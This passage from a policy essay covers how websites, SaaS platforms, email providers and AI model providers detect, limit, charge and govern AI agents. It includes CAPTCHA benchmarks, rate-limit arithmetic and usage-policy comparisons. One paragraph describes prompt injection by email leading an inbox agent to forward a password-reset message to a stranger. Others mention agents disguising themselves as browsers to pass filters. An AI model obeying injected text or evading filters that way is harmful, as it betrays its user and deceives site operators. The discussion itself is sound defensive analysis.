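| Customer | Yes | Yes | Usually passes | Usually high |
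| Customer using a screen reader | Yes | Yes | Cannot see it | Uncertain |
| Customer's agent | No | Yes | Depends on the model | Probably low |
| Fraudster's agent | No | No | Depends on the model | Probably low |

Tests for a human visitor give the same results for a customer's agent and a thief's. Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, acknowledges in *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* that both kinds of agent leave the same technical fingerprints, which indicate automation, not malicious intent. A site has to distinguish them by what they do next.

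The customer who uses a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud and lets her move around them by keyboard, is present but may be mistaken for software. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, some agents were identifiable because they jumped to a button without moving the mouse, and she reaches buttons the same way.

CAPTCHAs are reasonable on a sign-up page, where one attacker might otherwise open thousands of accounts. Passwords and payment checks are supposed to establish authority, while a CAPTCHA only has to make bulk abuse expensive. That is a weak justification for testing an established customer's agent as it buys one pair of shoes. John Mueller of Google, in a post that Momentic's *John Mueller* reproduces, asked whether sites should distinguish visitors by their actions instead of their software.

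### How people and models score

*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and AI agents on 20 types of puzzle in May 2025. It left out distorted text and simple image recognition because much simpler programs could already solve them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested newer models on existing puzzles and then on 27 new types that depend on cues such as shadows, reflections and movement. In June, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten puzzle types. Eight of those types also had a stricter version, which accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle.

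| Test | Best model | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Open CaptchaWorld*, May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, existing animal puzzle, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, 27 new types, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9% |
| Song and colleagues, ten types, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% |
| Song and colleagues, eight types with interaction checked, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% |

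Models have caught up with humans on many existing puzzles. Even on "Bingo", a harder puzzle that requires swapping two cells to complete a line, leading models succeeded 80–90% of the time.

The 5.9% is less reassuring than it looks. Liu and colleagues kept a new puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the trial examples and people solved more than 90%, so they selected for the gap they then measured. The models they tested also have newer versions now, which probably do better.

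They argue that cost would also deter attackers, since GPT-5.2's run cost about $3,100. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% for $6.50, so I doubt cost alone would be much of a deterrent.

One group of people solved the new puzzles in 98.8% of 268 trials, taking about 31 seconds per trial. Eight people without computing backgrounds solved them in 85.2% of 216 trials.

In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the same eight puzzle types fell from 88.0% to 23.8% once its clicks and drags had to fit the answer. Song and colleagues wrote those checks themselves and did not try to reproduce a full commercial system, so the size of the drop may differ on real sites.

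### A million visits

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless visitors than harmful ones if attacks are rare. Suppose a shop gets a million visits, with 1% from harmful software, 1% from customers' agents and the rest from people. If its filter blocks 95% of all software and mistakenly blocks 1% of people, it stops 9,500 harmful visits and 19,300 harmless ones, of which 9,500 are from agents and 9,800 are from people.

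| Visitors | Visits | Share stopped | Number stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 |
| Customers' agents | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Harmful software | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |

The filter stops 28,800 visitors, and 19,300 of them, or 67%, have done nothing wrong.

If the shop cut its error rate for people to 0.1%, it would stop only 980 people. But it would still stop 9,500 customers' agents, so just over half of the blocked visitors would be innocent.

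The result depends heavily on the share of traffic that is harmful. If it were 10% instead of 1%, with correspondingly fewer people, only about 16% of blocked visitors would be innocent. A shop under heavy attack therefore has a better case for a strict filter, although it would still turn away 8,900 people.

Puzzles have error rates too. If the shop gave all 980,000 people one of the new puzzles, about 12,000 would fail at the first group's rate and about 145,000 at the second group's. Most could presumably try again, but some would shop elsewhere.

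### Blocked by accident

Walmart seems to have stopped Muse unintentionally. *Why Walmart and OpenAI are shaking up their agentic shopping deal* (2026) reported in March that Walmart had not blocked other companies' agents and did not plan to. Walmart later became one of Meta's shopping partners. Muse still ran into checks on Walmart's site in the autumn, but Walmart said it had not built them to stop the assistant. That is believable because Walmart had agreed to let Muse shop there, whereas Amazon blocked it deliberately.

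In October Walmart joined Meta, the payment company Stripe and the AI company Sierra in backing an open protocol for personal agents. Sierra's Bret Taylor said the protocol would let companies tell bots from people and see what agents do on their sites, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined.

A shop owner may not control the filter either. In *OpenAI Ads getting blocked for crawler issues*, a merchant on Shopify's forum complained that OpenAI's crawler was still blocked after several weeks, even though the shop's robots.txt file allowed it.

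Another thread, *Aggressive bot detection with 429 errors AJAX Cart API*, describes Cloudflare challenges interrupting shopping carts when visitors used a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. The cart's software requested data in the background and received a verification page instead. A customer might then see only a cart that doesn't update, with no puzzle to solve.

People also get stuck on these tests. One visitor wrote in *No access to Walmart.com*, a post on Mozilla's support forum, that Walmart's "Press and Hold" test kept coming back no matter how many times they completed it. Such complaints don't show how often this happens. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects that people may face more of these tests as sites try to keep agents out.

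### Disabled visitors

Picture puzzles exclude blind people, and the usual alternative, a recording of spoken words or numbers, excludes people who are both deaf and blind. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's standards, has warned about this for two decades. In surveys by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, screen-reader users have repeatedly ranked CAPTCHAs as the most troublesome thing on the web.

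Harder puzzles could make this worse. Liu and colleagues designed new types that rely on sight even more than a grid of photographs does. They acknowledge the burden on disabled people and suggest offering other formats. A site would then have to make every format equally hard for software, because attackers can choose the easiest.

Behavioural scoring lets most visitors skip the puzzle, but someone who gets a low score by mistake may have no way to correct it. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) instead uses a thermal image to check for a person. Its user study had 50 volunteers, 20 of them with visual impairments. A heat test might suit a blind customer who has the right camera, but it would block her agent if she had left the room, because it requires a person in front of the camera.

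That would be a real loss to her, because an agent can operate a badly designed site that her screen reader can't handle.

### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential lets its holder prove digitally that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a person and hasn't already received a credential from it. The applicant's device stores the credential and, when a website requests it, uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the applicant holds a valid one.

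The site receives a pseudonym that stays the same each time a visitor returns, so it can limit her to one account or make a ban last. She has a different pseudonym at every other site, so sites can't combine their records by comparing pseudonyms.

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, by contrast, represents an account. One person might open twenty accounts but should get only one credential from each issuer.

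The main objection is about privacy. To stop anyone enrolling twice, an issuer has to collect something unique about each person, such as an identity document or an eye scan. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans irises for this purpose. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in the country for up to three months. Critics also fear that once credentials are common, sites everywhere will require them and anonymous browsing will disappear.

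Adler and colleagues reply that the cryptography separates enrolment from use. The issuer knows who holds a credential but can't see where they use it, and the site can confirm that the credential is valid without learning the holder's name. They also want several issuers, so that people have a choice and no single issuer holds all the records.

The reply is convincing about tracking if the software works as designed. It is weaker on enrolment, because a thief or a government could still obtain the issuer's records. And cryptography can't stop sites from demanding a credential for pages that anyone can now read anonymously.

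Credentials would help with some of the four visitors. The customer with a screen reader could prove that she is a person without solving anything, as long as enrolment was accessible. A customer could also link her credential to her agent, as Adler and colleagues propose, so that a site would know the agent was acting for a real person.

But the fraudster is also a person and can get his own credential. If a site caught him, it could ban him, and he would struggle to return under a new name unless he bought or stole someone else's credential. On his first visit, though, his agent would look as legitimate as the customer's. The site would still need something like a delegation token or a signed mandate to tell whether the account's owner approved the purchase.

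## Rate limits, paid access and email sending rules

A site that can't tell people from software can still limit how much each visitor uses it, or charge for that use. Platforms applied both controls to ordinary programs long before there were AI agents.

### How a rate limit works

Many services cap requests with a method called the token bucket. The server keeps a count of tokens for each account, adds new ones at a steady rate up to a maximum, and removes one for every request. If no tokens are left, the server refuses the request, usually with the error "429 Too Many Requests". An account with the maximum number of tokens can use them all in a burst, but after that it can only make requests as fast as the server adds tokens.

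Suppose a hotel site gives each account a bucket that holds up to 30 tokens. The site adds one token every two seconds, and each request uses one. An account that starts with a full bucket can make at most 30 + T/2 requests in T seconds.

A person comparing hotels might open 10 pages in five minutes and never come near the limit. An agent would make 200 requests for the same task, at the 20-to-1 ratio that platforms reported to Pattison and colleagues. It starts with 30 tokens and must wait for 170 more, so it needs at least 340 seconds, only 40 seconds longer than the person took.

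A stricter site might allow 10 tokens and add one every 15 seconds:

| Maximum tokens | Refill | Person's 10 requests over five minutes | Agent's 200 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | One every 2 seconds | No delay | At least 5 min 40 s |
| 10 | One every 15 seconds | No delay | At least 47 min 30 s |

The second limit wouldn't be a problem for an agent that works overnight, but a user waiting for an answer would probably give up. Neither limit affects the person, so a site can slow agents a great deal without detecting any of them.

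The site also has to decide whose requests to count together. If it counts by network address, and an agent provider runs 1,000 customers' agents from one address, they all share one limit. Under the looser limit, their 200,000 requests would take more than four and a half days. If the site counts by account, each customer gets a separate limit, but so does each of the 1,000 fake accounts that a spammer opens. A rate limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the site can tell accounts or agents apart, which is one reason sites want signed requests.

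### Load, mass abuse and single acts

Rate limits work well against harm that grows with volume, such as overloaded servers, password guessing and spam. They don't prevent a single unauthorised bank transfer, because one request stays under any limit. An agent that reads 200 hotel pages, by contrast, may slow the site but does no other damage.

A cap on customers' accounts also does not limit crawlers. In Cloudflare data that Pattison and colleagues cite, crawlers gathering training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users at the 2025 peak.

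Agents make some of the extra requests because they lack context. According to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a report by the SAP user group ASUG, Christof Momm, a software architect at the business-software company SAP, told customers that an agent with little context often resorts to trial and error, which multiplies its calls. A site could reduce that load without tightening the limit by giving agents a better interface.

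### API access as a licence

An API is often a better interface for an agent than a graphical one, because it provides documented commands instead of buttons the agent has to find. But developers use an API under a licence that the platform can narrow or withdraw.

The former API terms of Slack, a workplace messaging service, promised developers little. Slack (2022) granted a "limited license" and could end the contract "with or without cause, and without notice". Developers could not exceed the API's rate limits or use the API to compete with Slack. Slack capped its total liability at $100. Developers accepted any change in the terms by continuing to use the API.

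The customer has a separate contract with Slack. If Slack withdraws a developer's licence, the customer keeps her account and messages, but the tool she chose for reading them stops working.

### Slack and outside AI tools

Slack replaced those terms in May 2025. The new terms prohibit bulk export, lasting copies or indexes, and the use of Slack data in large language models, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). The businesses affected included Glean, which sells an AI search tool for companies and could no longer store Slack data long term, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025), citing Reuters.

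Slack also made its own app store, the Marketplace, the only proper channel for selling apps built on its API, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). It cut the rate limits for new commercial apps outside the store, and for new installations of older ones, on two commands that read conversations. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) gives the figures, from which the time to read a million messages follows:

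| App | Requests a minute | Messages per request | Time for a million messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built by a customer for its own use | 50 or more | 1,000 | 20 minutes or less |
| New commercial app outside the Marketplace | 1 | 15 | About 46 days |

Slack gave security as the reason. An unvetted app could extract large amounts of sensitive conversation data, and a copy stored outside Slack might not follow Slack's access controls, such as limits on who can read a private channel. Listing an app in the Marketplace is free for developers, but Slack reviews the app's security first. Marketplace apps kept their old limits, as did existing installations of apps outside the Marketplace.

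The new limit fits the worry about unvetted apps quite well, because it slows bulk copying but still lets an app read an occasional thread. However, passing the review doesn't restore all of a developer's earlier access. Dust, an AI company affected by the change, noted that the Marketplace terms also prohibit bulk indexing and enterprise search, which is Glean's business. Slack offered a search API that answers queries without letting the app keep the data, but in May 2025 only selected partners could use it.

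Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that platforms such as Salesforce shut down challengers and then re-create their products. He says Salesforce restricted Glean while negotiating preferential rights to data on other platforms. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest too. His argument is strongest on the storage ban, because an outside index could keep private channels private if it kept checking who may see each message, and Slack could have made those checks a condition of listing.

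Salesforce has let at least one rival into Slack. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI teammate that works inside Slack, and some Salesforce employees worried that it competed directly with the company's own Slackbot and Agentforce (Constantin, 2026, *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*). Salesforce seems to want control over which rivals enter and on what terms, which still gives it a great deal of power over them.

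### SAP's policy on outside agents

Large companies use SAP's software to manage accounts, purchasing and stock. SAP's API policy, issued in April 2026, bars the use of its APIs with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except by routes SAP has endorsed (SAP, 2026). The quoted wording is close to a definition of an agent. SAP may throttle, suspend or end access if a customer breaks the policy, and customers may not use proxies or custom code to get around it.

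SAP's main reason is load. Momm told ASUG that automated traffic to some products grew so sharply that SAP had to throttle some customers to protect others on the same system. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reported that SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, likewise said the company has to throttle an API when "millions of calls" arrive. Load is a reason to cap calls, but SAP's rule also covers agents that make only a few calls. Momm's other reason, the security of the new protocols agents use, better explains the endorsed routes.

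SAP has enforced much less than its written policy prohibits. In July 2026 ASUG found only one prohibited interface, ODP-RFC, which SAP had built for internal use and some customers used to extract data in bulk. SAP began blocking it with a security patch on 9 June, and customers could opt out until 31 December. A participant in SAP's webinar pointed out that the policy was stricter than the FAQ published with it. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to work within it.

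That leaves customers dependent on SAP's restraint. In *New SAP API Policy*, a statement by the German-speaking SAP user group DSAG, board member Michael Bloch called the uncertainty over the policy's place in the contract "unacceptable".

SAP would prefer outside agents to hand their tasks to SAP's own agents, such as Joule, which need fewer calls because they are already set up to work with its data. This is technically plausible, and it also puts an SAP product between the customer and every other company's agent. Customers can instead buy SAP's gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to present software to agents as a set of tools, or connect other companies' gateways at their own risk. In October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said that its agent gateway offered "full interoperability" with outside agents (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and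 Joule to drive agentic AI*).

### X's threat to suspend users

Slack and SAP regulate software that uses their APIs. X has sold API access since 2023, and in February 2026 X's Nikita Bier warned people who automate the ordinary app instead. He said that if no human is tapping the screen, X will probably suspend the account and "all associated accounts", even if the user is "just experimenting" (quoted by Social Media Today).

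X's reason for restricting automated replies is that its users want to hear from people. According to Search Engine Journal, Bier said X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies, and that such replies run counter to X's mission when no human is involved. This is a better reason than server load, because even a single chatbot reply can mislead other users. Pattison and colleagues generally oppose blocking users' agents, but they accept that some online spaces may need to keep agents out, though they want a concrete justification each time.

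Bier's threat covers more than that reason justifies. It would apply to an agent that reads its user's feed each morning and sends her a summary, because no human taps the screen. Such an agent doesn't speak to anyone on X. A rule against automated posting would serve X's stated purpose and still allow the summary.

The penalty also harms legitimate users when X applies it by mistake. In March 2026, a new spam filter wrongly classed some accounts as spam for about 12 hours, and X suspended legitimate users, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026). PiunikaWeb collected complaints about vague notices and appeals that X rejected instantly. One user reported losing an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months. These are users' own reports and don't show how often X makes such mistakes, but they would give anyone with a large following a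 reason not to try an agent.

### Charging agents for access

A platform can also admit agents and charge for them. Business software companies have a particular reason to do this because many charge by the "seat", or human user, and an agent can make thousands of API calls in a session without adding a seat, according to UC Today's *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access*. In 2026 ServiceNow, which sells workflow management software, began routing all outside agents through a layer called Action Fabric and said it would bill customers for each operation an agent completes.

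Salesforce also planned in October to make companies register outside agents as soon as November, a step toward charging for their use, according to The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps*. It had already pushed Fivetran, whose software moves data between business systems, and other firms to sell through its app store. This added a 15% commission, Drecksler (2025) reported in *Salesforce raises fees for apps that tap its data*. Fivetran said the change was more about revenue than security. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, for its article *Fivetran vs Salesforce dispute*, that it had changed its connector prices only once since 2016 and that they scale with usage, as is standard in the industry.

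Websites can charge for content as well as for computing. Yelp requires AI companies to buy a licence to use its reviews of local businesses. This requirement is workable for a company the size of Perplexity or Meta, but a small developer may not be able to negotiate a licence.

Pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare introduced in July 2025, replaces the negotiation with a price per page. The site answers a request with the code 402, "Payment Required", and states its price. The visiting software can then repeat the request and agree to pay, or leave. Cloudflare uses signed requests to identify whom to bill, collects the money and passes it on to the site. Cloudflare designed the system for crawlers, but agents could use it too. At a fifth of a cent per page, the agent reading 200 hotel pages would spend 40 cents.

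Pattison and colleagues see promise in such small payments. People won't stop to judge whether one article is worth two cents, but an agent could do it for them. But if the user pays a flat subscription and the agent provider pays the sites, the provider saves money when the agent reads fewer or cheaper pages, and the user may never learn which hotels her agent skipped.

### Prices that recover costs and prices that exclude

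A fee can recover a platform's costs or drive out a rival, depending on how large the fee is. Suppose a platform spends 10 cents to serve 1,000 requests, and an outside provider charges users $5 a month for an agent that makes 2,000 requests to the platform.

| Price per 1,000 requests | Provider's monthly cost per user | Left from the $5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 (the platform's cost) | $0.20 | $4.80 |
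| $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| $3.00 | $6.00 | A loss of $1.00 |

At $3 the provider loses money on every customer, while the platform spends only 20 cents per user on its own agent. The platform could truthfully describe both the lowest and the highest price as "based on usage". To assess a price, an outsider would need to know what the requests cost to serve and whether the platform charges its own agent the same amount. Competition law may limit the highest price, but that depends on more than these figures.

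The middle price may be reasonable even though it is above the cost of serving requests, so it is not proof of exclusion. A review site has to pay for collecting and checking its reviews, and a software company that loses seats to agents still has to recover its development costs.

By these measures, ServiceNow's charge per operation at least rises with use. A 15% commission is harder to defend as cost recovery because it depends on the developer's revenue, not the load on Salesforce's servers. SAP's customers couldn't make the comparison in May 2026, when Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* warned of a "2027 pricing cliff" that SAP was not yet discussing.

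### How email checks a sender

Email providers have dealt with automated senders for decades, and their rules are the oldest working example of this kind of control. Anyone can write any name in an email's From line, but receiving services now make this harder to exploit by running three checks against the internet's public directory of domain names.

Suppose the airline from the earlier examples emails a receipt from receipts@air.example to a customer's Gmail account, using a server with the address 192.0.2.10.

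1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The email carries a return address for delivery failures, which the customer normally doesn't see. Here it is also at air.example. Gmail looks up the list of servers that may send for that domain and finds 192.0.2.10 on it.
2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The airline's server has signed the text and some of the headers with a private key. Gmail fetches the public key that air.example publishes and confirms that nobody has altered the signed parts.
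3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** Gmail compares the domain in the visible From line with the domains that passed the first two checks. At least one must match.

The third check is needed because a forger can pass the first two. He sends the email from his own server with a return address at crook.example, signs it with crook.example's key, and puts receipts@air.example in the From line.

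| Check | Airline's receipt | Forged receipt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPF | Passes for air.example | Passes for crook.example |
| DKIM | Passes for air.example | Passes for crook.example |
| DMARC | From line matches | From line doesn't match |

The airline also publishes whether it wants receivers to reject messages that fail, put them in the spam folder, or take no special action. DMARCguard, which sells email tools, reports in *Google Yahoo DMARC requirements* that about 58% of domains that use DMARC choose the last option. A forged message that claims to come from one of those domains fails the check but may still reach the inbox if Gmail's other filters miss it.

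### Rules for bulk senders

Email authentication was voluntary for most senders until the large mailbox providers made it a condition of delivery. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from all senders, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders. Bulk senders must also include one-click unsubscribe in their marketing messages.

| Mailbox provider | Daily volume that makes a bulk sender | Start |
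| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5,000 messages to Gmail accounts | February 2024 |
| Yahoo | More than 5,000 | February 2024 |
| Microsoft | More than 5,000 to its consumer addresses | May 2025 |

The figure for Yahoo comes from a compliance checklist, *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*. Yahoo itself has avoided giving an exact number. Google enforced its rules gently at first, then more strictly. From November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, messages that break the rules face temporary and permanent rejection. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) noted that the requirements themselves had not changed.

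Bulk senders must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, as Red Sift's *Gmail's enforcement ramps up* (2025) notes. For 5,000 messages, that means fewer than 15 complaints.

Google has said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail fell by 65% after the 2024 rules, or 265 billion fewer messages that year. That is a large drop for a private rule, and the timing makes the rules the likely cause. But the figure doesn't show how much spam fell, since a spammer can buy a domain and set up all three authentication checks in an afternoon. The rules also let bulk senders set their DMARC policy to "none", which means they don't ask receivers to stop mail that forges their domain.

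### Agents in a user's mailbox

These checks identify the domain that sent a message, not the person or program that wrote it. If a user's agent writes to her landlord from her Gmail account, Google signs the message as it would if she had typed it.

Whether the bulk rules apply also depends on the route. Suppose 2,000 people use the same agent, and it sends three messages a day for each of them, all to Gmail addresses. If the messages come from the agent provider's own domain, the provider sends 6,000 a day and is a bulk sender, and 18 complaints about a few rude users would put everyone's mail at risk. If they come from the users' own accounts, the provider isn't a bulk sender. Google instead limits each account to about 500 messages a day for personal accounts and 2,000 for paid business accounts.

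Google has stricter rules for software that reads mail. An outside app needs the user's consent through OAuth, and its developer must pass Google's review, often with a security assessment if the app keeps mail on its own servers. Google also forbids developers from training general AI models on mail they obtain this way. An agent that works in the user's logged-in browser can read the same messages without OAuth consent or Google's review.

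On 24 November 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail and its other workplace apps. Business customers and developers complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents that use data from these apps, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. Google sells its own assistant for Gmail, so it faces the same suspicion as Salesforce.

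Security is also a serious reason to restrict email agents, because anyone who can email a user can try prompt injection on an agent that reads her inbox. If the agent obeys and forwards a password-reset message to a stranger, it has sent only one authenticated email, which is far below every sending cap. Restricting the agent's actions, such as by letting it draft messages but not send them, would protect her better than capping how many it sends.

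### What web agents could borrow from email

Signed web requests already work like email, in that a sender proves control of a domain and builds a reputation under it. Email's DMARC check also requires the visible name to match the verified one, and the same rule would work for web requests. An agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser while signing as its provider would fail such a check.

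Websites could also copy Google's email threshold, which places much stricter requirements on a company that sends 5,000 emails a day than on someone who sends ten. A shop could let a customer's agent make a few dozen requests under her account's normal limit, and require registration and a contact address only from providers that send thousands of requests. This would spare small developers most of the burden of getting onto approved lists.

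Google also published its requirements for email senders before it began rejecting mail on a large scale, and it tells senders why a message failed. A traveller whose agent gets a blank page from an airline's site receives no similar warning or explanation.

Other parts of the email system rely on features specific to email. A message has no effect until somebody reads it, so Gmail can put a doubtful one in the spam folder and let the recipient decide. Bank transfers have no equivalent folder, although a bank could hold a doubtful transfer until the customer confirms it. Spam complaints also come from recipients, who mostly have no stake in the sender's business. On a shopping site, the shop judges the agent, and the shop may sell an agent of its own.

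Companies send bulk email on their own behalf, while an agent usually acts for a customer inside the customer's account. Email's rules could therefore help websites manage large numbers of agents that browse, compare and write, but they can't be used to determine whether a customer approved a purchase.

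## Model and cloud providers as gatekeepers

If an email service suspends an agent's account, the agent can no longer send mail, but it can still shop and book flights. If a model provider closes the agent provider's account, the agent stops working on every website because it has no model to choose its next step. A cloud host can do much the same by shutting down the servers the agent runs on.

Model providers also see more of a task than other platforms do. At each step, an agent's software usually sends the model the user's instruction, a record of what the agent has done so far, and the contents of the current page. So the model provider, unlike an email service, can see what the agent did before writing a message. But the provider can't tell whether the user owns the account the agent is logged in to.

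A cloud host knows who pays for a server, how much computing it uses and where its traffic goes, but doesn't normally check what a customer's program is doing. Some companies provide both models and cloud hosting. Many businesses rent models through a cloud host, and Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that the models' makers can't see their prompts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its Claude models this way, but Anthropic presumably must rely on the cloud host to notice many violations.

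### From liability for text to liability for actions

The first terms for generative AI dealt with what models produced. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues examined the terms of 13 services, including ChatGPT and Baidu's ERNIE, between January and March 2023 (*Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, 2025). Nearly all gave users ownership of the output, and all made users liable if it infringed copyright. OpenAI also required ChatGPT's users to cover its losses from claims arising from their use.

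The "platformisation paradigm" in the title is the tendency of AI companies to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social networks did. The comparison is awkward because an AI company's own model generates the output, whereas a social network carries what its users write. The study was a small pilot, the terms it examined kept changing, and Edwards and colleagues describe their results as qualitative.

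Model providers now also hold users responsible for their agents' actions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that users are responsible for what its browsing agent does, including unexpected purchases. The terms of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* make business customers "solely responsible for configuring these agents". Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems.

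Holding the user responsible is reasonable when the user chose a harmful task, but harder to defend when the model makes the mistake. Google warns that auto browse may complete a purchase without permission, and the customer cannot inspect or repair the model.

### What the usage policies require

The main providers' policies differ most on when a person must be involved and on how agents may treat other companies' services.

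| Provider | When a person must be involved | Rule on other companies' services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Before high-stakes actions, including transactions and submissions | No breaking into or damaging them |
| Anthropic | Before high-risk advice or decisions take effect | No circumventing their safeguards or terms |
| Google | When automated decisions could harm someone's rights in a high-risk field | No disrupting them |
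| DeepSeek, November 2025 | No general rule for high-stakes uses | No compromising computer systems |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, housing, employment and medicine. This rule probably doesn't apply to an agent that books a $300 flight, but it probably does apply to one that files a mortgage application, because it covers "submissions" that materially affect a person's interests. The user would then have to review the application before the agent files it.

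Anthropic sets a higher standard for the reviewer but applies it to a different set of tasks. If a bank uses Claude to decide on the mortgage, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the bank must tell the applicant that it used AI. The applicant's own agent doesn't seem to need this review, because Anthropic exempts software that carries out a decision a person has already made.

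Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person concerned. An insurer's agent could therefore pay a claim in full by itself, but would need a person's approval to reject it or pay only part. The rule protects claimants, while insurers bear the cost of mistaken payments.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields "without human supervision", but doesn't define supervision. Google is more specific about its own agent, Auto browse. The agent may hand control back to the user to make a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, and it is meant to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form.

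A pause built into the software works even for users who have never read the policy. It would also help meet eBay's requirement that a human review orders, though not its separate requirement to get permission. But it protects only people who use Google's agent. A business that builds its own agent on Gemini has to add a pause itself.

OpenAI prohibits some tasks even when a person approves them. Political campaigns may not use its tools to build agents that talk to the public or to write messages for particular groups of voters, even if a human reviews each message. In July 2025, OpenAI also told users not to automate stock trades (*Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, 2025).

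### Rules on other companies' websites

Anthropic's policy could have the greatest effect on disputes between agents and websites. It forbids users to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Read broadly, this would make violating any website's ban on agents a violation of Anthropic's policy too. A traveller who sent a Claude-based agent to book on United could then lose access to both Claude and her United account.

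A narrower reading seems more likely. The clause is in a list of fraudulent and abusive practices, between manipulative products and plagiarism. "Circumvent" also suggests getting around a barrier, which an agent that only clicks "buy" may not do. The examples in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* include click farming, running many accounts to evade detection, and using someone's stored credentials to enter their account "without authorization". Anthropic doesn't specify whose authorisation counts, which was the question that divided Amazon and Perplexity.

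OpenAI's policies contain no general requirement to follow other sites' terms. They forbid breaking into or damaging other people's systems, and the guidance for ChatGPT agent forbids bypassing rate limits on OpenAI's own services. An agent that ignores a shop's ban on automated purchases may therefore breach the shop's contract but not OpenAI's.

The policies also restrict hiding the use of AI. Anthropic requires consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outsiders to disclose that they are AI. OpenAI's 2025 guidance forbids misleading others by concealing the role of AI in a task. Both rules plainly cover an agent that pretends to be human in a chat. It is less clear whether they cover an agent that browses under an ordinary browser's user-agent string, which misleads a traffic filter rather than a person.

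### Five sets of terms compared

In November 2025, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, collected the terms of five providers and sorted the clauses into 15 categories, such as child safety, weapons and fraud. Counting the categories that each provider's terms addressed gives this ranking:

| Provider | Categories addressed, out of 15 | Requirements for high-stakes uses |
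| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 15 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 13 | Yes |
| Google | 10 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 8 | No |
| xAI | 7 | Yes |

The ranking partly reflects the method. Davidson and colleagues took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, so those two companies were bound to score well. A category also counts the same whether a provider wrote one vague sentence about it or twenty specific ones. Some entries are debatable. For example, the comparison lists Google as having no rule against compromising computer systems, but Google's policy, last changed in December 2024, forbids generating content that helps disrupt other companies' infrastructure or services.

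DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the comparison, had no general rule for high-stakes uses but did forbid professional advice without suitable professional input. Its terms send disputes to Hangzhou, where it has its headquarters, while xAI's send them to Texas. A company with few rules in its contract can still be supervised in other ways. Edwards and colleagues note that since August 2023, China has required a form of licensing before generative AI models go on the market.

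Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with research. OpenAI required prior approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, a common subject in psychology. Its rules on deception also left it unclear whether a psychologist could mislead volunteers in an experiment approved by an ethics board.

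Providers' terms also restrict research on agents. Testing whether an agent resists prompt injection requires attempting an injection. Anthropic forbids such attempts against its products without prior authorisation, and OpenAI's current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". These rules give the companies a say over who may look for faults in their products. They may also stop attackers from passing off attacks as research, though attackers would presumably ignore the rules.

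Davidson and colleagues propose a standard research addendum that would permit genuine studies under ethical oversight. Their comparison identifies where the terms are unclear, but they didn't interview affected researchers, so they can't show how many projects researchers have abandoned because of the terms.

### How a provider suspends an account

Enforcement at the big model providers follows roughly this order:

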